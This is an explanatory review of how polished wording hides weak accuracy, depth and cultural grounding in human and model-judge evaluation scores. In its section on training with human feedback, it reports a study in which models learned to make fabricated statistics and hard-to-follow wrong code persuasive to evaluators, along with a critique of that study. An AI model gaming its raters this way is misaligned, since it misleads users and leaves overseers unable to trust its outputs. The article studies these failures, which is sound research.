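# Fluent but shallow text: how surface quality hides weak accuracy and cultural grounding in evaluation scores

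## How generated text is scored, and what the scores are meant to measure

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text in reply to a request. A second program can check some replies, such as the answer to a sum. An essay, a news summary or an explanation of a wedding custom has no single correct wording, so somebody has to read it and score it. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and developers use them to train new ones. Fluent but shallow text reads smoothly, but its content is wrong, thin or foreign to the culture it describes. It is a problem for evaluation because good prose can raise a score that people then take as a sign of good content.

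Language models now often score generated text. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on natural language generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, under 1% of the papers used a model judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. In 2025 the share was 46%, and the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 254 of the 679 papers with model judges compared the judge's judgments with people's.

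### Scoring formats

In the simplest format, the rater reads one answer and gives it a single overall rating, such as 7 out of 10. This is quick, but it combines everything about the text into one number. The rating is also unreliable when the judge is a model. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 model judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, making it hard to tell a good answer from a poor one.

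A rubric, or written scoring guide, splits the judgement into several dimensions. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, had a native speaker score answers about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria on four dimensions, each from 0 to 2, for a total out of 8. Two dimensions cover content, namely whether the cultural knowledge is true and how deep it goes. The other two cover the quality of the language and whether the answer fits the situation. A model judge can score all the criteria in one pass or each in a separate pass. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate passes for its main results, to keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next.

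In a pairwise comparison the rater sees two answers side by side and picks the better one or declares a tie. Researchers often turn many such choices into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If answers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives about 0.64.

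People and model judges use all of these formats and can combine them. For instance, a rater can compare two texts on fluency alone. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) also describe listwise scoring, where the judge evaluates a whole set of texts at once, and note that a judge may or may not have a reference answer to compare against.

### What the dimensions mean

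Fluency and linguistic richness describe a text's wording, regardless of what it says. Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to read the text is, and linguistic richness is how varied and elaborate its vocabulary, sentence structure and imagery are. Factual accuracy is how true its claims are. Depth is how specific, complete and explanatory its content is. Cultural grounding is whether the text reflects the practices, meanings and knowledge of the community it describes, as its members would recognise them.

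In a rubric, alignment means how well a text matches its target, so the term is unclear unless the rubric states the target. In the cultural alignment benchmark by Uzor and colleagues, the target is Igbo practice. A scoring prompt in *SeaPO* (2025), a paper on training models from preferences between answers, uses "alignment" to mean matching the intent of the question.

These properties often go together, but none guarantees another. Suppose someone asks a model what happens at an Ethiopian coffee ceremony. The replies below are invented.

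| Reply | High on | Low on |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian hosts brew their coffee from imported Brazilian beans and serve each guest a single cup. | Fluency | Factual accuracy |
| Host she roast bean in front of guest, after pour coffee three time. | Factual accuracy | Fluency |
| Amber dusk settles, velvet smoke unfurls, and the dark brew weaves its ancient spell over every waiting heart. | Linguistic richness | Depth |
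| The host roasts green beans, grinds them and boils them in a clay pot. She serves three rounds. Each is weaker than the last, because she adds water to the same grounds. | Depth | Linguistic richness |
| Roasting browns the sugars in the bean, and hot water then draws out caffeine and acids. | Factual accuracy | Cultural grounding |
| The third round carries a blessing, and a guest who leaves before it slights the host. The coffee plant first came to Ethiopia from Brazil. | Cultural grounding | Factual accuracy |
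| Turkish hosts simmer finely ground coffee in a small long-handled pot and leave the grounds in the cup. | Factual accuracy | Alignment with the request |

Coffee is native to Ethiopia, and its coffee ceremony traditionally has three rounds. The reply about roasting is perhaps the easiest to misjudge, because it is true and explains something, yet an Ethiopian reader would find nothing of the ceremony in it.

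Published rubrics use these words much less consistently. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that David Howcroft and colleagues counted 204 named dimensions of quality in 165 papers and could reduce them only to 71 distinct criteria. For example, *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) gives the dictionary sense of "correctness", conformity to truth, but then defines it as conformity to grammar rules. Under that definition, a model can score high on correctness even if nothing it told its users was true.

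Definitions of fluency also vary. The guidelines in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark, define it as how easily and naturally a text reads, and raters score correctness separately. One definition in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) also asks for sentences "with clear meanings", which comes close to judging content. Chehbouni and colleagues traced how later papers used the fluency criterion from SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters saw five summaries together and judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, on a scale of 1 to 5. Of three later papers that used model judges on the same data, one used its own definition and a scale of 1 to 3, and another asked only which summary was more fluent.

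On the *Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), researchers record how they ran a human evaluation, including whether each criterion assesses the form of the text, its content, or both. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark of Quebec French, reprints the datasheet's example of a form criterion, grammaticality, which counts as form because a grammatical sentence can still be false or nonsensical. An overall rating combines form and content, so readers can't tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

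### A polished false answer and a clumsy true one

An early experiment by Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, shows how an overall judgement can rank answers in the wrong order. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answer 40 general questions in 12 versions with different planted faults, and they corrected the results by hand. One question asked how to deal with stress. A polished version recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", an invented blend of flute-playing and yoga. Another version, with poor grammar but sound advice, begins "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation" and goes on to suggest sleep, healthy food and talking to other people.

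Four groups chose between pairs of the 12 versions: crowd workers hired online, 20 experts with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, GPT-4 itself, and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic. The table gives the Elo ratings for the two kinds of answer, both about 100 words long. The last column shows the result of applying the Elo formula to these ratings.

| Raters | Polished, several major factual errors | Clumsy, no factual errors | Expected score of the polished false answer |
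|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 1025 | 1015 | 0.51 |
| Experts | 892 | 1108 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 861 | 771 | 0.63 |
| Claude-1 | 979 | 904 | 0.61 |

Only the experts rated the true answer clearly higher than the false one. The crowd workers hardly separated the two, and both models rated the false one higher. GPT-4 did penalize factual errors. It rated polished, correct answers at 1482, and major factual errors lowered that rating by 621 points, while bad grammar lowered it by 711. The experts' ratings fell by 270 points for major factual errors and 54 for bad grammar. GPT-4 differed from the experts in how much weight it gave accuracy relative to grammar, which can't be seen from an overall rating.

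These figures are limited evidence because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, and the expected scores come from each version's record against all the others, not from a count of direct comparisons. Both model judges are also long obsolete, so the figures are historical. But they do show that a judge can penalise errors and still rank the two answers wrongly.

### How wording gets into the score

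Three different things can produce the wrong ranking, and each calls for a different repair.

Raters sometimes cannot check the content because they lack the knowledge, sources or time. Someone unfamiliar with Ethiopian coffee ceremonies can judge the grammar of a reply about one but not whether the custom it describes is real. The wording is then the only evidence they have, so relying on it is not unreasonable. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed people evaluating several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser and took more work to check, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, calls the result "epistemia", in which readers take plausible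 language as a substitute for truth.

Fluency is now a particularly poor guide to overall quality, because nearly all model output is fluent. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, argues that scoring readability has become less useful for this reason. He also reports a move from rating scales to having knowledgeable people mark specific errors, which directly helps when the problem is that raters cannot check what a text says.

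Fluent prose can sway a rater's verdict even when the rater checks for errors. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's written justifications and found that it sometimes rated an answer with several major errors above a short correct one, even after it had identified the errors. The prompt also asked for detail, which favours longer answers, so the instructions probably contributed. Psychologists call the general pattern the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression, or one striking feature, influences the scores for other dimensions. Edward Thorndike named it a century ago after finding, according to EBSCO, that one evaluator's ratings of trainees' intelligence tracked their physique about as closely as their leadership.

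*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, treats severity and halo as separate rater effects. A severe rater who marks every answer down by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. A rater influenced by halo gives a polished answer extra marks for accuracy and a clumsy one fewer, which can change the ranking even on the score meant to measure accuracy alone.

Other scores reward wording by design. The instructions to human raters in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) define "quality" as how human-like, fluent and coherent the text seems, so a polished falsehood can earn full marks without any mistake by the rater. *SeaPO* goes further with a scoring prompt that instructs the judge to ignore factual errors completely. It then averages structure, fluency, relevance, depth and consistency into one number from 1 to 10. These scores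 are reasonable measures of the qualities they define, but it is a mistake to read "quality: 9" as a statement about the content.

Adding up rubric scores can have the same effect less visibly. In the total that Uzor and colleagues use, language and fit carry 4 of the 8 points. A smooth, well-pitched answer that is entirely false would get 0 for truth, 0 for depth, 2 for language and 2 for fit, for a total of 4. A true answer in one bare, broken sentence might get 2 for truth, 0 for depth, 0 for language and 1 for fit, for a total of 3. The false answer scores higher even though each individual score is fair. Uzor and colleagues also publish the four scores separately, so readers can see where a total comes from, but a leaderboard that printed only the total would hide this. For fill-in tasks, the guidelines of *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, deduct one or two points for factual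 errors and say that an answer containing them should score below 3, however well it reads.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists call a property a construct when nobody can observe it directly and it has to be inferred from things people can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status. Income is an easy and mostly sensible substitute for it, but it misclassifies an artist who has a fortune and earns little. The quality, depth and cultural grounding of an answer are also constructs. A rater's impression of the text is a substitute for them, as income is for socioeconomic status, and it is misleading when the answer is fluent but shallow.

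A score is reliable if the same text would get the same score on another day or from another scorer. For essays, the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describe scorer reliability as agreement between judges who use the same criteria. A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. It also depends on how the score is used, since a score that is good evidence of a text's fluency may be worthless as evidence of its truth.

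Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error, which scatters repeated scores, and validity to systematic error, which pushes scores in one direction. Averaging over more raters shrinks random error but does not correct a preference for polish that all the raters share, so a panel's scores can be highly reliable without being valid.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare an evaluator that gives consistent results without measuring anything to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit changed only the wording, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When a small edit changed the claim's scope or certainty, and therefore the correct verdict, the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time.

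## Why human raters give fluent text too much credit

People also mistake good wording for good content, for reasons psychologists had largely worked out long before chatbots existed. Readers tend to find a statement truer when it is easy to read and understand, and a good first impression raises their scores for qualities they have not examined. Checking the facts would correct both mistakes, but it is slow, and rating tasks rarely leave time for it.

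### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

Psychologists call the feeling of ease in taking something in processing fluency. It describes the reader's experience, not a quality of the text like the fluency scored in a rubric. Grammatical, natural text is usually easier to process, but ease also depends on many other things. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting, the typeface, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent, none of which affects whether a statement is true.

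Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether ease of reading alone makes a statement seem truer. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at the rate expected from chance, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than chance.

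The effect is small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has a larger effect, which Dechêne and collaborators put at 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. The experiment is good evidence that ease of processing can influence judgements of truth, but because it tested colour, which is very different from prose style, it doesn't show how much fluent writing affects those judgements.

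People can also unlearn the habit of treating easily processed statements as true, at least in the laboratory. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood. Participants learned this more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. A rater who kept finding out that smooth answers were wrong might therefore learn to distrust smoothness, but most crowd workers probably never find out which answers they wrongly approved.

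### From one good quality to the others

Edward Thorndike's original evidence for the halo effect was a set of correlations, where 0 means two scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports the figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character. The textbook treats such high correlations between unrelated abilities as a sign of halo.

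A high correlation between fluency and accuracy scores doesn't by itself show that raters are biased. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that good qualities may really go together, in which case a perfectly accurate judge would produce the same correlation. With text, someone who knows a subject may also write well about it. To demonstrate a halo effect, an experimenter has to change one quality, hold the others fixed and see whether the scores for the fixed ones change.

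Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews, each about seven minutes long, with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a pronounced accent. In one he was warm and said he encouraged discussion, and in the other he was cold and distrustful of his students. Each of 118 students watched one version and rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale. The average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but very few of the second did.

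He might simply have smiled more in the friendly interview. To check, the experimenters showed the films without sound to another 34 students. Those who saw the warm version rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same as those who saw the cold one. (A silent film could not rule out a difference in the accent.)

The students did not notice this influence. When asked whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said no. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his accent and manner had made them like him less. This is a problem for rating guidelines that only ask people to judge each dimension separately, because raters can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice.

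### Two hundred trainee teachers

When people grade writing, the surface of the text can produce a halo effect. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Rezaei and Lovorn had raters score two doctored graduate-level texts. The raters gave high content scores to a text with good grammar and spelling even though it did not cover what the task required, and low content scores to a text that covered it but had poor grammar and spelling. They did so with or without a rubric.

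Texts altered in one feature can isolate its effect, but they can't show which features matter most in ordinary writing, where all of them vary at once. To study this, Trüb and colleagues used 34 unaltered stories about a family meal, written in English by sixth-graders learning it as a foreign language. Each of 200 trainee teachers scored four stories on nine aspects, using five-point scales. Two intensively trained raters with long teaching experience had already scored the stories, and the researchers treated their scores as the measure of the stories' actual quality.

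For each aspect, Trüb and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

teacher's score = β₁ × (expert score on aspect 1) + … + β₉ × (expert score on aspect 9) + teacher's general level + error

They first put all the scores on a common scale so that the weights (β) are comparable. An ideal teacher's punctuation score would depend only on the experts' punctuation score. There is a halo effect if a teacher's punctuation score also rises with the experts' vocabulary score while the experts' other scores stay the same. The table gives the weights for seven of the nine aspects. An asterisk marks a weight too small to distinguish from zero after correction for the number of tests.

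| Aspect the teachers scored | Weight of its own quality | Weight of vocabulary | Weight of spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Cohesion (how well the sentences link) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Level of detail | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Coherence | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12* |
| Complexity of grammar | 0.16* | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Correctness of grammar | 0.10* | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Communicative effect | 0.01* | 0.14* | 0.14 |

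Vocabulary and spelling each influenced seven of the other eight scores. Punctuation had a weaker influence, on four. Of the nine scores, level of detail comes closest to measuring depth, and vocabulary influenced it nearly as much as the detail itself did.

A rater can agree fairly well with an expert while measuring something else, so the usual check of comparing a rater's scores with an expert's can mislead. The teachers' grammar scores correlated 0.50 with the experts', but after controlling for the other eight aspects, grammatical correctness had no detectable effect on the teachers' scores. The teachers were mostly responding to spelling and vocabulary, which tend to be better in stories with better grammar.

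However, 77% of the 200 raters had never assessed an English text before, and the stories had so many misspellings that anyone would notice them. Models rarely misspell words, so spelling can hardly favour one model's answer over another's, but vocabulary still can. Content may also affect scores for language. Trüb and colleagues cite a 2025 study of older pupils' essays that found effects in both directions.

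### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a halo effect in ratings of model output while checking whether raters were paying attention. They asked crowd workers to mark errors in answers from models including Falcon 40B and Cohere's Command, and paired some answers with the wrong prompt. The wrong prompt made an answer irrelevant but did not make its facts less true, and the researchers had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the mismatched answers.

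A separate group gave the original answers overall ratings from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered these ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error.

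| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The researchers found errors in cautious answers at less than twice the rate crowd workers did, but in authoritative answers at about eleven times the rate. The workers judged the authoritative answers the most accurate, though these were probably among the least accurate.

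The researchers' percentages are rough because each of the five styles had only about 60 of the 300 answers. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the gap for authoritative answers is too wide for a handful of disputed cases to explain.

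Complex language, by contrast, made no significant difference to how many factual errors the workers reported, although complex answers got slightly higher overall ratings. This suggests that a confident tone misleads raters about facts more than elaborate wording does.

Hosking and colleagues told their workers to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes a pair, including the time to read the prompt and both answers.

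### Models that learned the style of a good answer

If raters reward style, a developer can improve a model's ratings without improving what it knows. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that this can happen by accident. They trained small open models on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers, hoping to pass on its abilities cheaply. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

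On a test of factual questions, however, two open models scored lower after the training. The larger fell from 20 to 15 and the smaller from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators' accuracy had dropped, but their style had come to match ChatGPT's closely. GPT-4 judged 57% of answers to be authoritative in tone before the training and 98% after it, the same share as for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time and the trained one 81%.

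Gudibande and colleagues show how ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it answered the same technical question about machine learning. Both answers have an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the imitation model's answer is completely wrong. A crowd worker who had not studied the subject would have had little chance of noticing.

The ratings did reflect a real improvement for users, however, because the imitators stayed on task while untrained models often failed to follow instructions at all. The factual questions were also a separate test from the 255 prompts, so nobody knows how many of the answers that workers liked were false. Imitation isn't always superficial, either, since training on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers raised the larger model's score to 27. These results come from 2023 models, and today's small models have far more factual knowledge,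 but the mismatch between ratings and factual tests could recur whenever a developer relies on ratings alone.

### Training a model on people's approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of mistakes that sound right, this process could teach the first model to make its mistakes more convincing.

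In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models, built on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. In the reading task, the model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. The reading task used two versions of the reward model, one trained on judgements of similar question-and-answer arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

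| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed after training. Laziness does not explain the result, since the readers used their full three minutes with both the untrained and trained models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When answers in the reading task were wrong, the untrained model had often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained model argued consistently and made up plausible statistics.

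In the programming task, approval rose because the errors became harder to find, and polish had little to do with it. After training, the model's wrong programs were less readable and had more tangled logic, so the students gave up following them and relied on a few simple tests. The programs passed those tests but failed harder ones.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since raised a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer, and that the reward model never saw the passages. Together, these flaws left the model almost nothing to learn except persuasion. When they repeated the training for the general-reward version with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward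 model was no longer misled.

They reran only this version and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators also have limited information, but their paper does not mention this. The objection is convincing but limited in scope. The experiment is still good evidence that readers under time pressure accept more wrong answers when the arguments are better made, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training with human feedback produces such arguments, though Chandna and colleagues agree that the incentive exists.

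### Longer explanations and surer readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and only 50% to 63% of them were correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations. A further experiment varied the length of the explanations and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

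*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers with and without an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the model, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who saw an explanation answered correctly 17.2% of the time, less often than those who saw no explanation. They were also more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, which might have revealed the mistake.

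A small experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior* (2026) shows that people's confidence can rise with little gain in accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

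These studies support the earlier findings but also limit them. Explanations help people when the answer is right, so some of the extra trust is justified. The studies also used models that are now old. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so readers who trust them will be right more often, but nothing in the experiments suggests that readers have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

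### When good writing is a fair cue

Fluency is part of quality, so raters are often right to reward it. A correct answer isn't much use if nobody can follow it. Clear writing also makes mistakes easier to catch. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had more trouble finding errors in tangled programs.

Good writing can be fair evidence of good content too. How strong that evidence is depends on how often accurate and inaccurate texts are polished:

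odds that a polished text is accurate = odds before reading × (share of accurate texts that are polished ÷ share of inaccurate texts that are polished)

As an invented example, suppose that 80% of human authors' accurate explanations are polished, compared with 40% of their inaccurate ones. Polish then doubles the odds that an explanation is accurate, so a reader in a hurry is right to consider it. Now suppose that 98% of a model's explanations are polished, whether or not they are accurate. Polish is then no evidence of accuracy. Judging accuracy by polish worked tolerably well with human authors but fails with this model, and the reader has no way to feel the difference.

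The ratio can also fall below 1. If the authoritative answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues contained more errors than the cautious ones, a confident tone should have made the crowd workers more doubtful, but they took it as a reason to trust the answer.

Wording can become informative again if it reflects the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations to sound unsure when the model's internal probabilities were low and confident when they were high. People still judged by the wording, but their estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

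### What expertise, time and sources change

Expertise helps. In Wu and Aji's experiment, only the experts clearly preferred the true answer. Training in the rating itself seems to help too. Trüb and colleagues tested their two experts' scores for signs of halo and found almost none, although they used a different statistical method for the trainees. But general competence is not enough. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programmers as evaluators, and between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the model's training.

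More time helps if the rater can do something useful with it. The correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had the same passages and no time limit, so the task was manageable without time pressure. But when Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people check factual claims, the time people spent barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10). Among those who had only a model's explanation, which they could reread but not check against another source, people who spent longer tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54).

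Some participants were given retrieved passages instead of the model's explanations. Passages let people check a claim against something other than the model's own account, but they can also create false confidence. Participants with passages were more confident than those with explanations, whether their verdicts were right or wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence in wrong verdicts was above 0.6.

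The order of the questions also matters, and it is easy to change. Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings from people who had just checked an answer for specific errors with ratings from people who had not. The first group's ratings followed almost every type of error more closely.

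## How model judges react to changes in wording and changes in content

A model judge's content scores may not depend on the content, even though the judge isn't affected by fatigue and may catch mistakes that a crowd worker would miss. As with human raters, the way to test this is to change one property of a text and see which scores change.

### Changing one property at a time

A perturbation test compares a text's scores with those of a copy that differs in one respect. Suppose a description of an Ethiopian coffee ceremony contains the sentence "She serves three rounds". Changing it to "She then proceeds to serve a total of three rounds" makes it clumsier but still true, so the accuracy score should not change. Changing it to "She serves two rounds" makes it false without affecting its fluency, so the accuracy score should fall and the fluency score should stay the same.

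Scores also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, left the answers alone and changed only the scoring prompt. When they reordered the rubric's score descriptions or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, about 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed. Some judges even give a different verdict when they receive the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by subtraction:

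effect of an edit = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change when the original prompt is repeated

If 12% of verdicts change after an edit and 4% change on a plain repetition, the edit's effect is 8 percentage points.

Edits that change only one thing are also hard to write. Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad scientific sentences with harmless filler, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something that was not in the evidence. For about two thirds of the first 46 padded sentences, most of the human annotators decided that the claim itself had changed. A judge that correctly changed its verdict on those sentences would have looked biased towards length.

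### Early judges mixed up the criteria

In 2024, Xinyu Hu and colleagues published an extensive early test, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They arranged 11 criteria in a tree, so that fluency, for instance, includes grammaticality, and faithfulness to the source includes not contradicting it. They designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one criterion and those above it in the tree. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 texts, most of them short, and 40 annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect.

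One text summarises a chat in which Brian tells Josh that other tablets are better than Apple's and that he can get a Samsung more cheaply. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell after six of the edits. An asterisk marks a score that should have fallen.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting fact (Brian now recommends Apple) | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49* | 2.52 |
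| Negation (Josh will not call Brian) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.42* | 0.24 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.01* | 0.23 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27* | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Sentences put in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15* | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11* |

GPT-3.5 rated summaries as less faithful when they contained spelling mistakes, a halo effect one would expect from research on human graders. But content affected language scores much more. A conflicting fact lowered fluency scores by 2.80 points, even though the edited sentences were as well written as before. So a low fluency score from GPT-3.5 could mean that the text was badly written or that it contradicted its source.

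GPT-3.5 also missed some of the damage. Deleting a sentence from a three-sentence summary hardly changed the summary's score for informativeness, the criterion closest to depth. A summary that contradicted its source about one event lost less than half a point for faithfulness. GPT-3.5 lowered every score when contradictions were glaring, but subtler faults lowered almost none.

GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller open model trained for evaluation, did worst at both and barely distinguished between the criteria.

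Hu and colleagues tried to fix this with better instructions. They described each criterion at five levels of detail, from the bare term to a description of every score. More detailed definitions brought the annotators' judgements closer to what the researchers expected, but GPT-3.5's scores followed almost the same pattern at all five levels. The judges reacted to grammar and contradictions even when the researchers left the criterion blank. Telling a judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Making it list the relevant errors first, check its own evaluation or read the definitions of the other criteria didn't reliably help either.

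All three judges are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. They do show that a model judge prompted for a separate accuracy score can return a general impression labeled "accuracy".

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues turned the two halves of a perturbation test into two numbers for each judge:

S (invariance) = share of edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged after which the judge keeps its verdict

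R (sensitivity) = share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the judge changes its verdict

An ideal judge has S = 1 and R = 1. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

A judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit with probability S and changes it after a meaningful edit with probability R. No edit belongs to both groups, so S and R can each take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the other is. Making judges insensitive to length, order and formatting could therefore raise S to 1 without showing anything about R. Averaging S and R doesn't help, since a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does both get 0.5.

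A judge can also become more sensitive, but less invariant, by changing its verdict more readily. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each for a graded score and set the cut-off between verdicts themselves, so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90. Before the test, three people labelled 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. The test used only edits whose effect most of them had confirmed: 246 that made a claim exceed its evidence and 96 that changed only the wording.

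| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 |

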